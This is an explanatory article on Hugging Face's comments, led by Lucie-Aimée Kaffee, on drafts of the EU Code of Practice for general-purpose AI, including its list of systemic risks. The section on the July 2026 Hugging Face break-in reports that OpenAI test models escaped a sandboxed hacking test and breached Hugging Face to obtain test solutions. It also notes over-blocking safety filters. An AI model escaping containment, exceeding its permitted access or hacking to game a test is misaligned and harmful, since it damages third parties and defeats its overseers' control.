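# Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Hugging Face and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

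## Who Kaffee is, and what the Code was meant to do

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee is a computer scientist who leads EU policy at Hugging Face, the platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In 2024 and 2025 she and her colleagues commented on successive drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Code is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in a process organised by the European Commission's AI Office. Hugging Face asked the experts for more public information about models, copyright rules that small developers can follow, and a different list of the large-scale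 risks that the most advanced developers must assess.

### From Wikipedia research to EU policy

Kaffee came to policy from research on online communities. She worked on the Wikidata team at Wikimedia Deutschland and then did doctoral research at the University of Southampton, according to *Lucie Kaffee*, a biography from the publishers' association STM. Wikidata is a database of structured facts that Wikipedia's language editions can draw on, and much of her work dealt with languages in which Wikipedia has few articles. She describes two such projects in *Ladies That FOSS Meetup*, a page of her publications and talks. ArticlePlaceholder pulls facts from Wikidata into small Wikipedias for topics that don't have an article yet, and Scribe helps editors in those languages plan sections and collect references. She has also worked at the University of Copenhagen and at HPI, a German computer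 science institute, according to event.ing.dk's *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*.

Two of her 2023 papers are more closely related to regulation. To make content moderation more transparent, she and two co-authors collected the public discussions in which Wikipedia editors argue over deleting articles. They showed that a model can predict both an editor's position and the policy behind it. The other paper reports a survey of language technology researchers about "dual use", the harmful use of tools built for good ends. Many respondents worried about misuse but few did much about it, so the paper proposed a checklist for ethics reviews. Kaffee had already published on the misuse of language models when she and her colleagues objected to how the Code's drafts handled it.

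Kaffee is EU Policy Lead and Applied Researcher at Hugging Face, according to OpenForum Europe's *Dr. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, and she has continued to do both policy work and research. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code, she posted in her activity feed, Hugging Face's *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, about a study of how five language models guess a person's culture from a name. The study tested 900 names from 30 cultures.

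### Hugging Face as host and as developer

Hugging Face started in 2016 with a plan to build chatbots and later became a platform for sharing AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*. In a report Kaffee co-wrote, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported that the number of models had reached 2.96 million by the end of July 2026 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026).

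The AI Act affects Hugging Face's business in two ways, the first of which is through other people's models. Most of the Act's duties for GPAI models fall on the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. By that definition, Hugging Face does not become a provider just because somebody uploads a model to its site. But offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, so for many developers, uploading is probably what makes the duties apply. If those duties are too heavy for small teams, fewer of them will publish models, and Hugging Face will have less to host. The company therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for small developers, though that alone does not make its argument wrong.

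Hugging Face also develops models itself. Its robotics library, LeRobot, includes models, and Kaffee's Hugging Face profile page, *Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, lists a group called "Hugging Face Smol Models Research" ("smol" is slang for small). When the company releases its own general-purpose model in the EU, it is the provider and has to meet the duties directly.

Most of what people download from Hugging Face probably falls outside the GPAI rules. Under the European Commission's rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission equates that amount of computation with a model of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large dataset. Models below one billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads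 among models of known size, 华尔街见闻 reported. The Commission can still treat a smaller model as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

Most people who adapt an existing model are also exempt. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then they need to document only their own changes. The Commission began consulting on these thresholds only in April 2025 and set them in guidelines that July. Nobody who commented on the three drafts of the Code knew what the thresholds would be, which may explain some of the worry about small developers.

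Hugging Face's position predates the Code. In 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, the company issued a joint paper with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future, which Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗* summarises. The six organisations asked lawmakers to exempt people who only share open-source components in public repositories, and to set proportionate requirements for "foundation models", then the common term for what the Act calls GPAI models.

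### What the AI Act asks of model providers

Article 53(1), points (a) to (d), sets out four duties for providers of GPAI models. The text below follows the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official version as of July 2026. Article 55 adds duties for GPAI models "with systemic risk", the most advanced ones. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) covers two of the five entries in this table.

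| Provision | What the provider must do | Who gets the result | Lifted for open-source models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Document the model's capabilities and limitations | Downstream providers, who build AI systems on the model | Yes |
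| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody in particular | No |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Summarise the content used for training, on an AI Office template | The public | No |
| Article 55(1) | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The AI Office, and where appropriate national authorities, for incident reports | No |

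Only point (d), the training data summary, requires the provider to publish anything. Documentation under point (a) is only for the authorities, and documentation under point (b) goes to business customers. Researchers, journalists and rival developers have no right to see either, and Hugging Face's requests for public transparency address that gap.

EU law lets rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The copyright policy under point (c) must provide for identifying and respecting these reservations, often called opt-outs. Open-source developers also need such a policy, along with the training data summary. They are exempt from providing documentation to authorities and customers and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that anyone can already inspect a model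 whose developer has published its weights (the trained parameters), its architecture and instructions for its use. The exact conditions for the exemption, such as those on payment, matter a good deal in practice and are discussed with the final Code.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for GPAI models. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models with less training compute. The Commission is also reviewing the 10^25 figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. An open developer whose model is in this class has every duty in the table, just as a closed company does.

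*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces a broad definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. Article 55 doesn't list such risks, so the Code's drafters had to, and their choice became the main point of dispute with Hugging Face.

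### Why a voluntary code

The other duties are nearly as open-ended. Article 53 does not specify what a copyright policy should contain, or which of the many technical signals on the web count as a valid rights reservation. Article 55 requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but names none. In EU product law, industry standards usually fill such gaps, and a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for GPAI models, and writing one takes years.

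Codes of practice entered the AI Act late in the negotiations, probably because of a November 2023 paper in which the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the final Act, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

Signing the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a standard would, because it creates no presumption of compliance. But a provider who doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, and can expect more requests for information. With signatories, the Commission mostly checks whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office promised that for the first year it would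 treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Companies had another reason to take part in the drafting. If the process had failed, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules.

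The AI Office wrote the template for the training data summary in-house, separately from the Code. It showed participants in the Code process its preliminary ideas and took their feedback until 31 January 2025. Every GPAI provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code's chairs therefore had no control over some of the text that matters most to a company that cares about openness on training data.

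### How the drafting worked

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office opened a public consultation and invited people to help draw up the Code. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work on Code of practice* (2024) reported that the consultation had received almost 430 submissions by the time it closed in September, and that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had answered the invitation. Hugging Face responded to the consultation.

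The opening plenary took place online on 30 September 2024. Participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every GPAI provider. The other three dealt with systemic risk, the part of the Code that applies to the fewest companies. They covered how to identify and assess that risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally.

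| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four separate documents |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code, in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security |

The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the deadline, so the final text came more than two months late.

After each draft, participants could speak in working group meetings or send written comments within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs and vice-chairs, thirteen unpaid independent experts selected by the AI Office, wrote the drafts. Most were computer scientists or specialists in AI governance. They could adopt a rule even if many participants opposed it.

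Companies that develop GPAI models had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants met the chairs mainly in large plenary sessions where few people got to speak, unless they asked for a separate meeting. The Act gives some support for this difference in access, because it invites providers to take part in drawing up a code and lets everyone else "support the process". The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Comparing Hugging Face's requests with the next draft therefore usually can't show that a request caused a change.

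### Kaffee's own part

Hugging Face describes its policy work as a company-wide task involving researchers, engineers and the legal team. Its public list of submissions to governments doesn't include authors for the EU entries, so other sources are needed to establish who did what.

Kaffee's colleague Yacine Jernite wrote in a short post on Hugging Face that he submitted the comments on the first draft with Kaffee and Bruna Trevelin. He then set out their main points in a blog post of 12 December 2024, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024). Kaffee's activity feed lists that post among the articles she published and credits it to Jernite "and 1 other", so she was very likely its second author. The comments on the third draft, in Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) of 13 March 2025, appeared under her own account, with one co-author whose name the feed doesn't show.

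Under her username, frimelle, in *[WIP] Updates on the EU policy docs*, Kaffee also proposed adding both blog posts to the company's list of submissions, and the list now includes them. Other entries on the list are comments on the second draft, from January 2025, and a response to the Commission's consultation on its guidelines, from May 2025. Nothing ties Kaffee by name to either, so they are best read as the company's positions.

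## Comments on the first two drafts, November 2024 to January 2025

Participants had until 28 November 2024 to comment on the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Jernite's blog post summarises the submission he made with Kaffee and Trevelin and then expands on systemic risk, so some of his points on that subject may not be in the submission. In the post, Hugging Face largely approved of the transparency rules, had mixed views on copyright and wanted the experts to rethink the list of systemic risks.

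The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came five weeks after the first. The chairs had received 354 written submissions on the first draft, and the industry association CCIA Europe asked in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) how they could have taken account of so many in so little time. The chairs wrote that they had mostly clarified the text and added detail, and that they might not have reached the passages they left unchanged, so the absence of a request from the second draft doesn't mean they had rejected it.

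Hugging Face addressed its January 2025 comments on the second draft to the working groups on transparency, copyright and risk assessment, according to its list of policy materials. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chairs received 336 responses in that round. In December 2024, Trevelin, Kaffee and Jernite published a guide to the AI Act for open-source developers.

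### Documentation for customers and the public

In Measures 1 and 2 of the first draft, the experts set out the Act's two documentation duties in a table showing who would receive each item. Authorities and downstream providers would both learn a model's size, its licence and the main characteristics of its training data. Only authorities would learn how the developer had designed the training process and checked the data for bias, how much computing power and energy it had used, and how the model had performed in tests. The experts encouraged companies to consider publishing any of this information, but did not require publication.

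Hugging Face thought these measures were heading in the right direction. It asked the experts to make several of the items reserved for authorities available to downstream providers and outsiders as well, and to encourage public documentation. It also asked for wording that suits models developed collaboratively in the open.

CDT Europe (2024), a Brussels civil society organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, made a similar request and explained it in more detail. A company that builds on a model needs to know what the developer optimised the model for, because that affects which uses it suits. Biases in the original data can carry over into the finished product. The company also needs to know if the developer ran no tests.

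Industry associations wanted less disclosure. In *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, CCIA warned against forcing developers to share their "secret recipe" with competitors and the public. Jordan Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that disclosure could help people misuse powerful models and would give companies less reason to invest. Heiber also doubted that the AI Office could keep sensitive files safe.

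These objections are strongest against publishing a detailed training method, which a competitor could copy. Test results and energy use reveal much less about how to build a model. Because of the open-source exemption, the disclosure Hugging Face was asking for would have meant extra work mainly for closed companies and little for its own users.

The second draft gave downstream providers no more of the information that Hugging Face and CDT Europe wanted them to have. Training design, energy use and test results were still reserved for authorities, and publication was still optional. Downstream providers would also have learned less about training data. Under the first draft, they would have learned what fraction of the data came from each source and whether the developer had filtered out harmful or private material. In the second, European Commission experts reserved the fractions and the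 details of filtering for authorities and left downstream providers a general description.

Open-source developers got one clarification in the second draft, where the experts stated that the documentation measures don't apply to models covered by the open-source exemption. CDT Europe had complained that the first draft seemed to require every provider to have an acceptable use policy, although most open-source licences deliberately don't restrict how people use the software.

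### Copyright policies and opt-outs

Under Measures 3 to 5 of the first draft, every provider would draw up a copyright policy covering a model's whole life. To collect web pages, providers would use only crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. The Commission could invite companies to discuss common machine-readable opt-outs, though small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could skip these talks.

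Hugging Face welcomed the effort to agree on standards. If every developer recognises different opt-out signals and handles complaints in its own way, small developers can't find the tools they need, and individual authors and artists have to work out each company's rules separately.

Hugging Face objected to Sub-measure 3.1, which required a copyright policy, on the same grounds. It argued that practice would probably fragment if each developer wrote its own policy. This would burden open projects and people who make datasets most, since they have less money for compliance and other people use their work in many more ways. Hugging Face asked instead for common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development.

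The experts could not have dropped the policy, because the AI Act requires each provider to have one. The objection is therefore strongest as a request for a shared template. People who only make datasets have no duties under the Code, so the rules would affect them indirectly, through developers who have to check the data they use.

Hugging Face was also concerned about requirements that don't fit the way people build and use open datasets. Jernite did not say which requirements he meant, but Sub-measure 3.2 is probably one of them. It required developers to investigate a dataset before signing a contract with its supplier, but anyone can download an open dataset without contacting the people who made it.

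Under the second draft, a developer who can't get assurances about a dataset, particularly a public one, would read its description and examine random samples to judge whether its makers had complied with copyright law. Nobody would have to check every work, and SMEs would not have to document their assessment. For a small team, these rules are clearer than the first draft's but probably more work.

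In the second draft, SMEs also no longer had to name a person responsible for the copyright policy. But they lost their exemption from measures to stop models from reproducing protected works, and had to make "best efforts" like everyone else.

The experts also weakened the work on common standards that Hugging Face had welcomed, replacing talks led by the Commission with encouragement to join voluntary efforts. Robots.txt remained the only opt-out signal that every developer's crawlers had to follow. For other signals, developers had to make best efforts in proportion to their size. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objected that robots.txt is of limited use for music and audiovisual works, which rightsholders mostly distribute outside the open web. It wanted developers to commit to any standard that emerges later. A single signal makes compliance easier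 for small developers, but relying on robots.txt alone leaves some rightsholders without a good way to opt out.

### The list of systemic risks

In Measure 6 of the first draft, the experts listed six risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to treat as systemic. Hugging Face objected to each of them.

| Risk in the first draft | Hugging Face's objection | Treatment in the second draft |
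|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | The harm is real, but it's unclear how to measure it in a model apart from its use | Narrowed to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Recent research shows that this remains a remote concern | Kept |
| Loss of control over powerful autonomous models | Speculative, with no clear definition or account of how it would happen | Renamed "loss of human oversight" |
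| Automated AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably | Not a risk in itself, at most a factor in other risks | Merged into loss of human oversight |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation, such as election interference | Depends too much on context to evaluate or prevent in the model itself | Narrowed to harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Same as for cyber offence | Kept, but without intentional misuse |

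Hugging Face was more worried about what the list left out. It expected most large-scale harm to come from companies that use immature AI very widely, without meaning to hurt anyone. Its main comparison was the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security software update crashed computers around the world. Something similar could happen if critical systems run on AI-written code. Hugging Face also mentioned models that summarise a person's history to help an authority decide on unemployment benefits. The experts had named major accidents and privacy violations in the first draft, but only as examples of further risks that companies "may identify".

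Hugging Face suspected that the list followed the largest developers' priorities. The experts had to find measures that companies would agree to, and several large developers had already published safety frameworks about the same risks. The suspicion was an inference from this overlap, and the second draft only partly supports it. One of the experts' criteria for choosing risks was that existing work, including work by developers, had shown how to assess them. Another was that major international documents, such as a United Nations report and the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, recognised the risk. The experts could have arrived at much the same list from those documents. CCIA, by contrast, complained that developers had too little influence, since they made up only 4% of the participants.

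According to Hugging Face, the choice of risks also puts small developers at a disadvantage. A small team can use shared, open tools to prevent a harm when researchers agree on how it comes about. Otherwise, each company has to work out its own approach, which is easier for a large one. People outside the industry also can't easily challenge scenarios that a few companies have defined and measured themselves, especially if the companies make no claims that anyone could disprove.

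The argument is less convincing for small developers than for outside researchers. The experts assumed that only a few models would carry systemic risk, so most developers who share models on Hugging Face would never have to assess any risk on the list. Outside researchers' access to data and funding may depend on which risks companies have to study.

CDT Europe, which does not sell models, agreed that the experts had their priorities "backwards". It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the cyber or weapons risks from existing technology, but a lot of evidence of bias. Still, it wanted to extend the list rather than replace it, and asked for entries on privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It also wanted to remove "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, partly because a harm to a small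 minority might not count as large-scale.

### Hugging Face's alternative

Hugging Face proposed three groups of risks, organised by how the harm arises:

- AI used inappropriately in critical settings. For example, faulty AI-generated code could cause a global outage. Hugging Face suggested research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended.
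- Threats to information security that grow with scale. Heavy use of personal data could lead to more breaches like the one involving Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Researchers could develop ways to train models on less personal data and test how well models guess personal details.
- Abuse that AI makes much easier to carry out at scale. Hackers could search terabytes of data for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords. Researchers could measure how well a model does both at its intended tasks and at harmful ones, to show the trade-off between them.

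The hacking example is close to the experts' own entry on cyber offence, so the two sides disagreed less about that risk than the post suggests. They disagreed much more about loss of control, which doesn't fit into any of Hugging Face's groups. Developers have limited control over misuse in critical settings, since much depends on how their customers use a model. Hugging Face acknowledged this and wanted to address risks at every stage from training data to deployment.

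Hugging Face also wanted independent researchers to lead the study of risks. Under the first draft, each developer would assess its own models, with outside help in some cases. Hugging Face suggested that a body such as the AI Office's scientific panel could coordinate the researchers. Developers would give them timely information about their design decisions and the early properties of their models, then adapt the researchers' findings to their own products.

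The proposal depends on Hugging Face's argument that the choice of training data and of where to use a model usually affects risk much more than small gains in performance do. Many developers face the same choices, so one study can help all of them, and smaller companies don't have to repeat the work. Independent researchers also have less of a conflict of interest than a company judging its own product. The approach would work less well for a danger that first appears in one new model before its release, when only the developer can examine it.

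CCIA opposed even a smaller role for outsiders. It argued that lawmakers had already rejected mandatory third-party assessments, and that few outside organisations could carry them out in time.

In the second draft, the experts sought a compromise that would give researchers better access but let companies still lead the assessment. A company would need an outside assessment before release only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the assessment itself. After release, providers of closed models would have to give independent researchers access and protect those who followed the rules from retaliation. Providers of open-source models could meet this requirement through the release itself.

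### The case for listing unproven risks

The experts had reasons for including severe harms that nobody had yet shown to be likely. The first draft of the European Commission text provided for stricter measures against "uncertain risks of severe harm", requiring providers either to act on such a risk or to show convincingly that it was extremely unlikely. In the second draft, the experts added the precautionary principle, the idea in EU law that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious threat. They also explained their criteria for selecting risks, including whether the harm happens fast, sets off further harm or cannot be reversed.

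This is a good argument, particularly about weapons. Hugging Face and CDT Europe relied on evidence about models that existed in 2024 or were about to appear, while the experts were writing rules for models released in 2025 and later. Regulators can wait for the first cases of many harms and then correct the rules, but the first clear evidence of the risk of a biological attack could be the attack itself. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a low probability is not enough to remove a catastrophe from the list.

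But the precautionary principle doesn't determine which unproven risks to include. If AI failures shut down hospitals or power grids, the harm could also spread fast and be hard to reverse. That is a reason to list Hugging Face's main concern too. CDT Europe's point about resources still applies, because companies that spend more time on one risk have less for the others.

The experts partly accommodated the critics in the second draft by adding a list of further risks that companies would commit to considering. It included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and the danger that many systems fail at once because they all rely on a few models, which is similar to Hugging Face's CrowdStrike example. The five main risks remained compulsory, but the status of the additional ones was unclear because in a later passage the experts only "invited" companies to draw on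 them.

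## Comments on the third draft, March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March, and participants had until 30 March to comment. Kaffee and her co-author posted Hugging Face's comments on 13 March. They liked much of the new text on how companies should assess systemic risk, but objected to three of the four risks that remained compulsory. They also thought the experts had neglected transparency and copyright, where the rules affect most models. They argued that people already understand these issues well enough to write clear, enforceable commitments.

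### Changes Hugging Face welcomed

Under Measure II.1.2, a company would explain in advance how it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it would define measurable levels and treat at least one as unacceptable. Hugging Face expected this to make release decisions more transparent. The AI Office would benefit most, because it would receive the full documents. The second draft had required companies to publish redacted versions, but the third required this only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

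Hugging Face also approved of the standards for evidence. Companies would have to use rigorous methods, learn from past incidents and gather information that isn't specific to one model, for example by reviewing training data. This fits its earlier argument that training data is important.

Another new measure would let developers reuse the results of an assessment under the Code if their model was derived from one that had already passed. The experts kept this narrow because they feared a loophole. The derived model would have to score no higher than the original on general benchmarks, and its developer would need to know the original well. The experts assumed this knowledge only for a company's own models and for "fully open" ones, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Many open models come without training data, so developers who built on them would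 first have to show that they knew enough.

Hugging Face was most pleased with an appendix in which the experts recommended reviewing the Code every two years. It thought regular updates would let companies focus on present dangers instead of guessing what the technology will look like years ahead. The experts also wanted to allow emergency updates if large-scale, irreversible harm was imminent, but had not worked out how.

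### The four compulsory risks

The experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of other risks for companies to consider. They said they had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other EU laws deal better with some of the other risks. Major accidents, critical infrastructure and privacy, which were central to the alternative list Hugging Face had proposed in December, also stayed off the compulsory list.

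| Compulsory risk | Definition in the third draft | Hugging Face's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Concrete, with plausible scenarios that help developers measure and reduce the risk |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop | No immediate risk from current models |
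| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour, particularly over several exchanges, so that they make decisions that cause significant harm on a large scale | No convincing evidence that more advanced models make much difference, and no fixed definition |
| Loss of control | Inability to oversee and control autonomous models, with possible large-scale threats to safety or security | Closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard |

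Hugging Face no longer doubted that developers could measure the risk of cyber offence, perhaps because the experts had adopted narrower wording since its December comments. It acknowledged that assessments might be expensive for small developers at first, but said that collaboration could reduce the cost.

On biological weapons, Hugging Face quoted a recent study that found no immediate risk from language models or AI tools for biology. The study also called for more work on how future models, which the Code was meant to cover, could increase the risk.

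New evidence came within months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help. Both companies were judging their own products, and neither had confirmed the danger. Still, strict safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, so a company has little reason to adopt them just to make a model seem powerful. Hugging Face may have been right about the models of March 2025, but that was a weak reason to leave the risk off a list meant to last two years.

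Hugging Face's claim that developers could define "harmful manipulation" as they liked was only partly correct. The experts defined it and referred companies to the Commission's guidelines on manipulative practices that the AI Act prohibits, but they did not specify how much harm counts as significant or how to measure a model's contribution to it. Each company would set its own levels of acceptable risk, even where its commercial interests conflicted with public health. The experts also suggested treating the risk as present unless a company could rule it out beyond reasonable doubt, but ruling it out is hard without an agreed test. About a year later, companies that had signed the Code were still discussing with the Commission how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

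Hugging Face dismissed the research on loss of control that the experts had cited in an FAQ. It objected that most of this work came from companies that profit when their models seem powerful. It also thought the researchers described models in overly human terms and revealed too little about the systems they tested, especially the training data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Sixteen months later, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, though the company did not yet know which model the agent used. The agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with the platform's public models and datasets.

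OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reported. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test solutions. Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month, and Fortune (2026) called the incident the first significant autonomous AI hack.

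Much of this fits the draft's definition of loss of control, which covers autonomy, poor alignment with human intent and evasion of human oversight. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but nobody had asked them to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it needed to improve its models' alignment, as well as its safeguards and monitoring during tests. Hugging Face's objections to the earlier research don't apply here, because it had its own record of more than 17,000 events from the attack and began analysing them before it knew whose models were involved.

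The incident was far less severe than the worst cases people associate with loss of control. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to an extreme focus on a narrow test goal. Neither company reported that the models had tried to gain lasting power. In the draft, the experts' example of an unacceptable level of loss of control was a model that sabotages the development of future models.

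The break-in also involved cyber offence, a risk that Hugging Face had agreed companies should have to assess. But OpenAI was already assessing cyber offence when the incident happened. Such a test measures how well a model can hack and doesn't necessarily show whether it will attack a target that nobody chose, which is a reason to assess loss of control separately. The experts had also foreseen that the test itself could be dangerous. Under Measure II.4.6, a company that made a model more dangerous to test it would have to strengthen security accordingly, partly to prevent harmful actions by the model.

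Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This supports Delangue's view and is good evidence that defenders need access to open models, but it does not make loss of control any less plausible.

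### Whether small developers can show diligence

Hugging Face's main argument was that a developer can't prove it has taken meaningful care when scientists haven't agreed on how a harm comes about or how to measure it. This argument applies even if the three risks are real. A large company with closed models can still run tests loosely related to the risk and present the results, but small developers need shared methods, as Hugging Face had pointed out in December.

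This argument mostly still holds after the break-in. One of the largest developers could lose control of its models during a test, but that doesn't mean a small developer would know how to test for it. If anything, the break-in suggests safe testing is expensive.

Parts of the draft support Hugging Face's argument. Companies would have to define measurable risk levels for every compulsory risk. The evaluation results they gave the AI Office would have to be rigorous enough for a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal, which would be difficult if researchers disagree about what to measure. The draft also defined "state-of-the-art" methods as those recognised by industry consensus or the AI Office, which would give the largest companies considerable influence over which methods qualify.

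Under the third draft, companies could use qualitative estimates where numbers were inadequate, and an SME that could not meet the standard for evaluations could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. Larger companies would have to share tools and best practices where necessary to deal with systemic risk, while SMEs would only have to make best efforts to use them. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has since published an example safety framework for companies, which covers all four risks and which anyone may copy. It is based mainly on the third draft. A small company that copies it saves some writing but still has to run the tests.

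Hugging Face was disappointed that the experts had become less keen on sharing evaluation data. In the third draft, the experts left sharing optional and told companies not to share data that could help people misuse a model or that could end up in training sets. These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but less convincing reasons to withhold results, which would help small developers see which methods work.

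If the experts would not drop the three risks, Hugging Face asked them to move these to the optional list until the next review in two years. Large companies could continue their research in the meantime. The change would have been smaller than it sounds, because companies would still have had to assess any optional risk that they could reasonably foresee in a model and that was specific to its advanced capabilities. But they would no longer have had to define measurable levels for it, and they could have argued, as Hugging Face did, that loss of control was too implausible to foresee. Without an emergency update, loss of control would still have been on the optional list in July 2026.

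### How many companies the rules would cover

The experts expected few small developers to face these problems. According to Hugging Face, the experts put the number of companies with systemic-risk models at 5 to 15 in their FAQ. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a separate set of questions and answers, mentions "a handful of companies" but adds that this number may change.

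Hugging Face expected this to change, because small, specialised teams were increasingly building systems that matched the best available, often by starting from open models and doing only part of the development themselves. It argued that rules these teams could not follow would concentrate the technology in fewer companies and deprive researchers of open models they use to study the risks on the list. It added that when the experts promised "proportionate" requirements, they mostly meant proportionate to the risk rather than to the developer's size.

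Hugging Face's concern probably doesn't apply to most small teams, because the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. But the Commission can also classify cheaper models as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. This could affect a small team that caught up with the leaders cheaply, which is the kind of developer Hugging Face had in mind. The measure on derived models would not help that team if its version was more capable than the original.

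The number of companies affected was therefore probably small in 2025, as the experts assumed. Hugging Face's argument is about companies that could join them later, which the draft gave only limited help. To count as an SME, a company needed fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover below €50 million or a balance sheet below €43 million. A small team owned by a large group might not qualify, because the group's figures could count too.

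### Less information for customers

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) puts the documentation duties into a single form. Companies would give downstream providers the information meant for them without being asked. Authorities would have to go through the AI Office, state a legal basis and purpose, and request only what was strictly necessary.

Hugging Face considered the transparency commitments much weaker than before. It first objected that downstream providers would no longer learn the composition of a model's training data. They need this to judge test results, because a high score means little if the model has already seen the questions. Requiring all developers to disclose it would also help those who want to document their data but fear attracting more legal scrutiny than their less open competitors. Hugging Face hoped that the public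 training data summary would provide some of this information.

It was more concerned that only authorities would learn about energy use, evaluations and the steps a developer had taken to deal with personal or prohibited data. Downstream providers should get evaluations and details of data filtering because they need to know where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run. Energy use has little bearing on safety, but disclosing it would let customers and the public compare models' environmental impact.

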